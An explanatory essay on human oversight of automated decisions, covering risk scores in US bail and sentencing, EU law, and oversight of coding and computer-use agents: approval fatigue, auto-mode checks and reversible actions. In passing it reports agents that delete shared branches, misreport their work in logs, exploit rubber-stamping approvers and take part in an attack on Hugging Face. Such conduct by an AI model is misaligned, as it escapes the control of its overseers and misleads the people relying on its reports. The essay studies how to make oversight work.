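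Pretrial release in the United States is a useful test because many courts there use risk scores and researchers have studied the results. After an arrest, and before any court has found the defendant guilty, a judge or similar official decides whether to release him on a promise to return, require him to deposit money as bail, or keep him in jail until trial.

### What accuracy leaves out

A hearing lets the defendant supply facts that no form covers, such as that he missed a court date because he was in hospital. It works only if the listener can understand those facts and change the decision. Many people think a hearing matters even when it changes nothing, because it treats the defendant as someone who can answer for himself, not only as another person with a certain record.

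The defendant also needs to know the real reasons for the decision so that he can challenge it. If software produces a result and an official then writes an explanation, the explanation may sound sensible but have nothing to do with why he is in jail. *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing, describes the case of Loomis, a defendant whose judge had seen a risk score from a company that kept its method secret. Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score relied on improper factors, such as his gender. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

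Mercy means punishing someone less than the rules justify because of something about that person. A programmer could build in a lighter punishment for first offenders, but that would be another rule, because everyone who met the condition would receive it.

Accountability requires someone whom others can question, overrule or remove from office. A program holds no office, and although its maker can pay damages, the maker did not consider the defendant's case and decide to jail him.

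These arguments support involving a person only if that person hears the defendant, considers mercy, gives her own reasons and answers for the result. A judge who signs a detention order solely because the score is high does none of this. She can blame the score if the decision turns out badly, and the defendant gets nothing from her that the software could not have given him.

The argument from reasons is also weaker than it looks, because some risk scores are simple sums of published points. A defendant can see exactly what counted against him in such a score, whereas a judge's hunch may be much harder to inspect. The arguments from hearing and mercy are stronger, because both depend on noticing something the score's designers did not anticipate.

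### How a risk score reaches the judge

One widely used score is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It rates two risks from 1 to 6, that he will miss a court date and that he will commit a new offence, and adds a warning flag if the risk of violence is high. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and supervision. The judge, who is in the loop, is free to ignore the recommendation.

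An official in the loop may hear a lot about a case or very little. In Dane County, Wisconsin, lawyers for both sides speak at the first hearing. At one hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defence asked for a second chance. The official called it "a close call" and used the score to decide, choosing to "go along with" the PSA, which favoured release without payment.

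In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges at this stage decided online, without a hearing. They based their decisions on the charges, a short sworn police statement, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in some cases, the PSA.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that included a locally developed score. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing. This practice satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but it gives the defendant little chance to be heard.

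### Judges who override the score

Angelova and colleagues studied whether judges improve on the score when they override it, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

Comparing a judge's decisions with a risk score is hard because nobody can see what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If she had followed the score, she would also have released 80, but only 70 of them would have been the same people, and 11 of those 70 are among the 16. The other ten are in jail. The failure rate under the score would be 14 per cent if all ten behaved well and 26 per cent if none did. The judge's rate is 20 per cent, so she may have done better or worse than she would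 have by following the score.

The real data had the same gap. When Angelova and colleagues tried the best and worst assumptions about detained defendants, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

They used the rota to narrow this range. A defendant's judge depended largely on when he was arrested, so different judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain score, and their cases show how such people behave when free. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if one had. They then compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look bad merely for being lenient.

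On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing at random in which cases to override it. Most of these judges would fail the test for reviewing mammograms, because they introduced more errors than they corrected.

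The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the score on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of information that the score lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after one defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk people in unrelated cases.

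The study's estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones, so a court could not use them to let only those judges override the score. The results also depend on extending the trend correctly, although several other methods gave similar answers. The results measure only how well judges predict, which is a fair standard here because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They don't show whether defendants received a proper hearing or honest reasons.

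### What happens when judges see the score

Dane County let researchers study a different question, whether showing judges the PSA improves their decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the study as the first randomised field trial of such scores. The official received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings and decided without it in the rest.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40 per cent of its cases. Random assignment partly solved the problem of unseen outcomes because, on average, both groups contained the same share of people who would stay out of trouble without bail. If, for example, officials with the PSA released 560 such people per 1,000 defendants and officials without it released 540, then those with the PSA must have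 imposed 20 fewer needless bail orders per 1,000, even though nobody knows the total number of needless orders.

The PSA did not significantly change the number of wrong decisions. Officials agreed with its recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for either sex, although an early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had suggested that the PSA might spare women unnecessarily harsh decisions.

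The study also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA automatically. No group in the trial did this, so the study could produce only a range of possible results. Even so, the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the officials' decisions did.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the findings from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the recommendations as given, including their strictness. Even when a score ranks people well, the recommendations based on it can call for bail too often. The scores also differed, and the Dane County officials heard from lawyers before deciding, which may have given them better information.

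The trial's final results were no more encouraging. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that 28 per cent of defendants in the PSA group were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. They also found no effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

One explanation they offer is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Another is that bail decisions had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently depending on the decision. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have changed little, and the small effect of bail is a larger problem than who makes the predictions.

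Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. A comparison with figures from a preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues shows that the Utah judges disagreed with the PSA in the opposite direction.

| Share of all cases | Judge required bail, PSA favoured release | Judge favoured release, PSA was stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, PSA not shown | 9.4% | 20.7% |
| Dane County, PSA shown | 7.4% | 17.1% |
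| Utah, PSA not shown | 52.7% | 5.0% |
| Utah, PSA shown | 46.1% | 5.6% |

In Utah the PSA made judges more lenient. The greater one thinks the burden of bail is on the people who have to pay it, the more this looks like an improvement. Imai and colleagues also point out that two defendants with the same risk score can respond differently to bail. One might behave if he had money at stake, while the other would offend anyway. Statistics can't determine how much needless jail is worth accepting to prevent one crime. A judge has to make and defend that choice case by case, or a council has to do so when it approves the formula.

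### When a judge's error may be mercy

Departures from a risk score are harder to interpret at sentencing because judges may legitimately pursue several aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but the study found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims other than reducing risk.

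An earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Many people also think that youth reduces blame. When a judge gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than his risk score suggests, the sentence alone does not show whether the judge underestimated the danger or accepted it for the sake of fairness.

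The study therefore cannot show that the judges were wrong to depart from the score. It was also not a randomised trial, so other changes in the courts may have affected the results. And when someone serves a long prison sentence, researchers cannot observe what that person would have done outside, just as they cannot when someone is detained before trial.

If judges are showing mercy, they should be able to say so. A written reason such as "shorter because of his age" would let an appeal court check whether the judge shows all young defendants the same mercy.

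### Who takes the blame

A score can also change how much a judge has to answer for. The economist Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation protects the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

This protection from blame may do some good, because fear of blame can push judges to detain too many people. The mistake is public when a released defendant attacks someone, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. However, the protection also weakens the claim that the judge is there to take responsibility.

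More public pressure does not seem to solve the problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Voters can punish only the mistakes they see, so a reviewer who reads the reasons for a sample of both detentions and releases would give judges less cause to err on one side.

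### What European law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

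Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop. The word "solely" in the article creates a loophole, since a company could have an employee click "approve" on every result and claim that a human had decided.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it refused to give details and argued that it only supplied information, while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA claimed it had not made the decision.

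The judgment shifts attention from whether a person took part to how much the result depended on the machine. How often staff depart from the score is a rough sign of that dependence, but it does not show whether their decisions are good. The mid-Atlantic bail judges departed from their score in 18 per cent of cases, so they were clearly not approving it automatically, but most of the judges made the results worse.

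Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the quality of supervision by requiring the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Baum and Laux interpret this as requiring a person on the loop with a real capacity to intervene, which they distinguish from the usual reading of Article 22.

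For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The requirement puts two people in the loop and, as with double reading of mammograms, helps most if they judge independently.

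An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Can overseers do what the law expects?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and by letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the official who failed to catch the error.

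An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports part of this criticism. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

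People may do better in real jobs, where they have time to learn how a system behaves. But discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. If software approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of equally qualified women, each refusal may look reasonable. Only someone who compares hundreds of results can find the gap, and a loan officer working through individual applications can't easily do that.

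Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

Dane County's trial shows what such evidence could look like. It gave the county good reason to ask whether the PSA was worth using, which no official could have judged from a single hearing. Institutional review can fail too, since a committee can approve a system as carelessly as a clerk approves a refusal. It can replace the overseer as the main check on discrimination and general accuracy, but it cannot replace the person who hears the case, because it cannot listen to a defendant who was in hospital on his court date.

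### Granting, refusing and hearing an appeal

The need for a person depends partly on which way the decision goes. Someone who qualifies for a welfare benefit and receives the money promptly has little need for a hearing, mercy or a long explanation. A mistaken payment costs public money, and recovering it can cause hardship, but the agency can limit both by capping automatic payments and checking a sample soon afterwards. Software can therefore grant clear cases with people out of the loop.

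A refusal should need a person's approval. The reviewer should be able to contact the applicant, consider facts that the form left out and grant the benefit herself, and she should sign reasons she can defend. Staff can find time for this if they review only the likely refusals. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications and software can safely grant 8,000. Spending half an hour on each of the other 2,000 takes 1,000 hours. If staff spread the same hours over all 10,000 applications, each would get six minutes, about as long as one of those bail hearings.

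Favourable decisions can also do harm. A loan can ruin a borrower who cannot repay it, and a released defendant may threaten a witness. A court could release low-risk defendants after a few hours unless a judge stops it, which would put the judge on the loop and give the prosecution time to object. Only a judge who has heard the defendant should order detention.

An appeal needs a different person in the loop, with the power to reverse the decision. She should form a view before she sees the software's score. If she notices a pattern, such as a run of successful appeals from people with the same kind of job, she can also report it to whoever is responsible for the software.

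The chance to appeal does not make up for a careless refusal, because many people never appeal. They may not know they can, or may assume the computer was right. An appeal can also come too late, since a defendant refused bail may spend three weeks in jail before winning.

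## Software agents: approving each step or watching the work

A software agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a single task, whereas a welfare office makes one decision on each application. Nobody can review each action as carefully as a judge should review a detention order, so the person responsible for the agent has to choose which actions to check and when.

A software agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to carry out a task in several steps. Coding agents write and change programs, while computer-use agents work through a web browser or other applications. Both work in a loop. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, for example, the model drafts a plan and proposes a first action, such as searching the project for a certain word. Engineers call this proposal a tool call. The model only produces text, so a surrounding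 program runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then proposes an edit, the program makes it and runs the tests, and the model uses any error message to propose another edit. The loop continues until the model outputs a question or a message that the task is finished, or until it is interrupted.

The surrounding program can pause between each proposal and its execution to ask the developer for permission. She can also control the agent at other points.

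| What the person does | Position |
|---|---|
| Sets permissions before the agent starts, such as which folders it may change | Out of the loop for each action, within limits set in advance |
| Approves the plan | In the loop for the plan, but not for the actions that follow |
| Approves each action | In the loop for each action |
| Watches and interrupts | On the loop |
| Reviews the finished change before anyone uses it | In the loop for adopting the change, out of it for actions the agent has already taken |

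Developers combine these approaches. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers set controls in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it as it works and review the results afterwards. Much of their oversight therefore happens before anything has gone wrong.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the options by the user's role. They argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its ability, because developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They illustrate this with a single agent and a single request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

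| User's role | How the work gets done | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reports | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel | The user edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The user comments, asks for changes and can pause the agent |
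| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs something like a password or a signature on a consequential action | The user approves or refuses |
| Observer | The agent does everything | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

The approver comes fourth of five roles, even though the name suggests authority, because the agent so seldom asks for approval. She decides on the few actions that reach her and may never see the rest. Her control depends on whether the right actions reach her, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. They also worry that approvers will start to agree to everything, and that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit this.

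The five roles may be more useful to designers than to users. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) used them in a draft questionnaire for developers. People who tested it found the roles slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

### From approving to interrupting

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed its settings.

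People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, letting the agent run and stepping in when they want to redirect it. Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require approval of every action.

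The figures fit this interpretation but don't show that watching is safer. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that somebody was there, but not that they prevented any harm. Even experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption, and the data cannot show whether they were watching during those turns.

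Anthropic also sees only its own customers. Those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, or may do harder work that calls for more correction. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify them. Claude estimated that a person was involved in 73 per cent of the actions that customers' own agents took through Anthropic's public interface, but manual checks showed that it sometimes detected a person where there was none. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since an agent that stops less often can do more work.

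### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they can be critical. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and few have a preference about routine steps such as how an agent lists the files in a folder. Testing whether people notice danger requires showing them a dangerous request.

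Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

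This looks like approval fatigue, though testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment and may have assumed, correctly, that no command could hurt anyone. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably refuse more often, but even tripling the 13.6 per cent refusal rate would leave most of the dangerous commands approved.

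Anthropic ran the experiment to support a change to its product. In "auto mode", another AI model checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Otherwise, the model approves or blocks these actions in place of the user, who is usually on the loop. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026.

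Auto mode blocked 937 of the testers' dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943. A human reviewer, like a second reader of mammograms, adds little unless she catches what the first check misses. She might do better if she saw only a few difficult requests, but the experiment did not test this.

The 89 per cent figure applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, auto mode missed 17 per cent. The company says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that it may be a step backwards for someone who examines every action.

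Independent studies, which rely mostly on self-reports, also find that people often approve agents' actions carelessly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so knowing about the risk does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Another possible explanation is that the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site and had to discard nearly two-thirds of the responses, so the exact percentage may not hold for developers in general.

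In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, 30.8 per cent of survey respondents said they reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using one, because the user becomes "more of a maintainer of AI".

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever instructions the file contains, so a developer can approve it without knowing what it will do. A message such as "this will delete 212 files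 outside your project" would let her judge the effect before approving it.

### How much time approval takes

Even a reviewer who never got tired could run out of time. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000. If 10 per cent of those actions need approval and each approval takes 90 seconds, every hour of agent activity creates 2.5 hours of review.

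At 90 seconds each, one person can handle 40 of those 100 requests an hour, and her fan-out is at most 20 agents. After eight hours, she has answered 320 requests and another 480 are waiting, which is 12 more hours of work. To keep up alone, she would have to decide each request in 36 seconds and never take a break.

The company could hire three reviewers, or it could review the work at a later stage. Each agent could work on a private copy of the software, and a person could review each finished change before it enters the shared version, where it becomes harder to reverse. If a change takes 100 actions, the 50 agents finish 10 changes an hour. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 50 minutes, so one person can just keep up.

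The time saved depends on how long the final review takes. Under the first arrangement, each change needed ten approvals of 90 seconds, or 15 minutes. A final review that also takes 15 minutes saves no time, and reviewing a large change may take longer. The final review may still be a better use of the time, because the reviewer can see how the edits fit together and has to stop her other work only once.

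A final review also misses anything that leaves no trace in the finished change. The code can look perfect even if the agent copied a password to an outside website or deleted a colleague's data while working on it. Reviewing at the end is therefore safe only if limits set beforehand keep the agent away from passwords and other people's data, or if it must stop and ask before using them.

### Does approving the plan help?

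Approving a plan takes less time than approving every step, and it lets a person correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach by asking 248 people to complete six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, with an agent in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither.

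| Share of tasks completed correctly | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Setting an alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No involvement | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Steps only | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan only | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and steps | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Across all six tasks, the differences were too small and inconsistent to show a clear benefit, but three of the tasks show when intervening could help or hurt. In the currency task, the original plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Only editing the plan could fix this, and few participants managed it. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and editing often made it worse. In the trip task, the plan was also right, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could correct this only while the agent was working.

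Involving people therefore helped when they could act at the point where the error arose, and did harm when there was no error to correct, as can happen when a radiologist reviews accurate software. He et al. used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that often made mistakes. A newer agent would probably produce more correct plans, so users would have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a correct plan worse.

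The researchers had expected people who worked on a plan to be better at judging whether to trust it, but they were not. In the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, between 3 and 27 per cent of participants judged correctly, depending on the task and condition. A wrong plan can still read well. The agent also completed only two-thirds of the tasks that had a top-rated plan. Taking part in both stages increased participants' mental load.

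Reviewing a finished run has similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that lets its user edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Despite these controls, people and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

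Participants found the agent's record of its work long and repetitive. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent recorded in its log that three items were in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. An agent's own log is weak evidence of what it did, much as an official's reasons may not explain a decision that software made.

The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a final study with twelve people, the interface helped participants find errors faster but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A company that measured only time saved would miss this overconfidence, although twelve people are too few to measure these effects precisely.

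Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Checking the result against something outside the agent's account, such as the basket or the aquarium's price list, avoids this mistake but takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Unlike fatigue, which passes after a break, lost skill may not come back. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that "oversight degrades the overseer", arguing that agents erode the abilities people need to oversee them.

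The argument begins with the load on the user, who has to pursue her own goal while judging whether a rapid stream of actions is safe. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. She also loses practice at the work, as did the industrial operators Bainbridge described.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi then add that companies train AI models partly on users' reactions, which did not happen in Bainbridge's plants. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the company treats those approvals as signs of success, training can produce agents that write plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Users then check the plans even less, and the company learns even less from their approvals about whether the agent was right.

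The evidence supports some of these steps better than others. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with attention falling as the number of prompts grows. Wu and colleagues found that many developers still considered supervision mentally demanding, even though most said agents had reduced their workload. Neither result shows that anyone had become less able to find a fault.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws its evidence for lasting loss of skill mainly from research into other uses of AI, from older automation and from developers' own accounts. One study it cites measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may reflect less effort at the time, but it doesn't show that a developer loses the ability to read code. The paper presents no new data, and it calls the feedback through training a potential loop. That loop would be hard to observe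 from outside, because only the companies know which approvals they train on.

Anthropic's usage figures show that experienced users interrupt agents more often than less experienced users do. This complicates the argument but doesn't refute it. If experience simply made people passive, experienced users would interrupt less. They may have learned when to step in. But someone can get better at directing an agent while getting worse at doing its work by hand, and the interruption rate doesn't show whether that is happening.

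A better test would be to follow developers for a year and periodically ask them to find planted faults without help. If those who relied on agents got worse at this than those who wrote code themselves, that would directly support the strong version of the claim.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that better tools are needed but doubt that users will read long explanations closely, and the experiments with Magentic-UI support this doubt.

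Their remedies don't depend on the strong claim. They suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions as a batch and regularly do some work unaided. Employers could rotate people between tasks, and could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors would measure the quality of oversight directly, unlike approval rates. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could misuse the results to judge staff. Most of these measures are easy enough to try before anyone settles how much skill people lose.

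### Asking before what is hard to undo

If people can check only a few actions carefully, the best ones to check are those that are hard to reverse. A developer can undo an edit to a file if the project keeps earlier versions, but she cannot unsend an email to a customer. If a password becomes public, she can replace it but cannot make it secret again.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public interface appear irreversible. At that rate, eight of the 1,000 actions an hour in the earlier example would be irreversible. One person could spend five minutes on each, more than three times as long as before, and still need only 40 minutes an hour. The share will vary with the work, and nearly half the actions in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. An agent that answers customers'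 emails might take an irreversible action every few minutes.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on where the agent performs it. Deleting a table is harmless in a copy of a database but can be a disaster in the one customers use. Someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet takes seconds to correct the same day, but after three months it may have passed into invoices and tax returns. So reversible actions still need some later review, perhaps of a sample.

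The agent should not be the only judge of which actions are reversible, because it may misread its surroundings. Anthropic has recorded a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a project). A rule enforced outside the agent, such as one that blocks any deletion in shared storage until a person agrees, still works when the agent has misunderstood and doesn't realise it should ask. Such rules can't anticipate everything.

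Two events in July 2026 show what review can do before and after an action takes effect. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a public software project, so this one was in the loop before the code could affect other people. The case shows that a maintainer can stop such code, but not how often maintainers would notice it.

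Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents had a role in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. OpenAI identified that role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Review at that stage can establish what happened and lead to tighter limits on later agents, but it could not stop any of the actions in the attack, which had already taken effect. The reviewers were therefore out of the loop for those actions, however thorough they were.

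Designers can also make more actions reversible, so fewer need approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and changes that take effect in stages. An agent that saves an email as a draft has done almost all the work, and its user can read ten drafts together before sending them. A company can release a change to 1 per cent of its customers first and withdraw it if complaints rise. These measures slow the work somewhat and use some storage, but they lengthen the decision window, which gives people who watch an agent a realistic chance to correct it.

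Users seem to want this too. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, the developers asked for firm limits, visible actions or results that could be undone in more than half of their answers.

How much authority an agent should have therefore depends on what surrounds it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, reach a similar view from interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and telecommunications. They propose that an agent's authority should match the testing, containment and human oversight around it, since too much authority creates danger and too little creates pointless friction. They have not tested this hypothesis with measurements. On this view, a company should make sure it can restore whatever its agents change before it lets them run unattended overnight.
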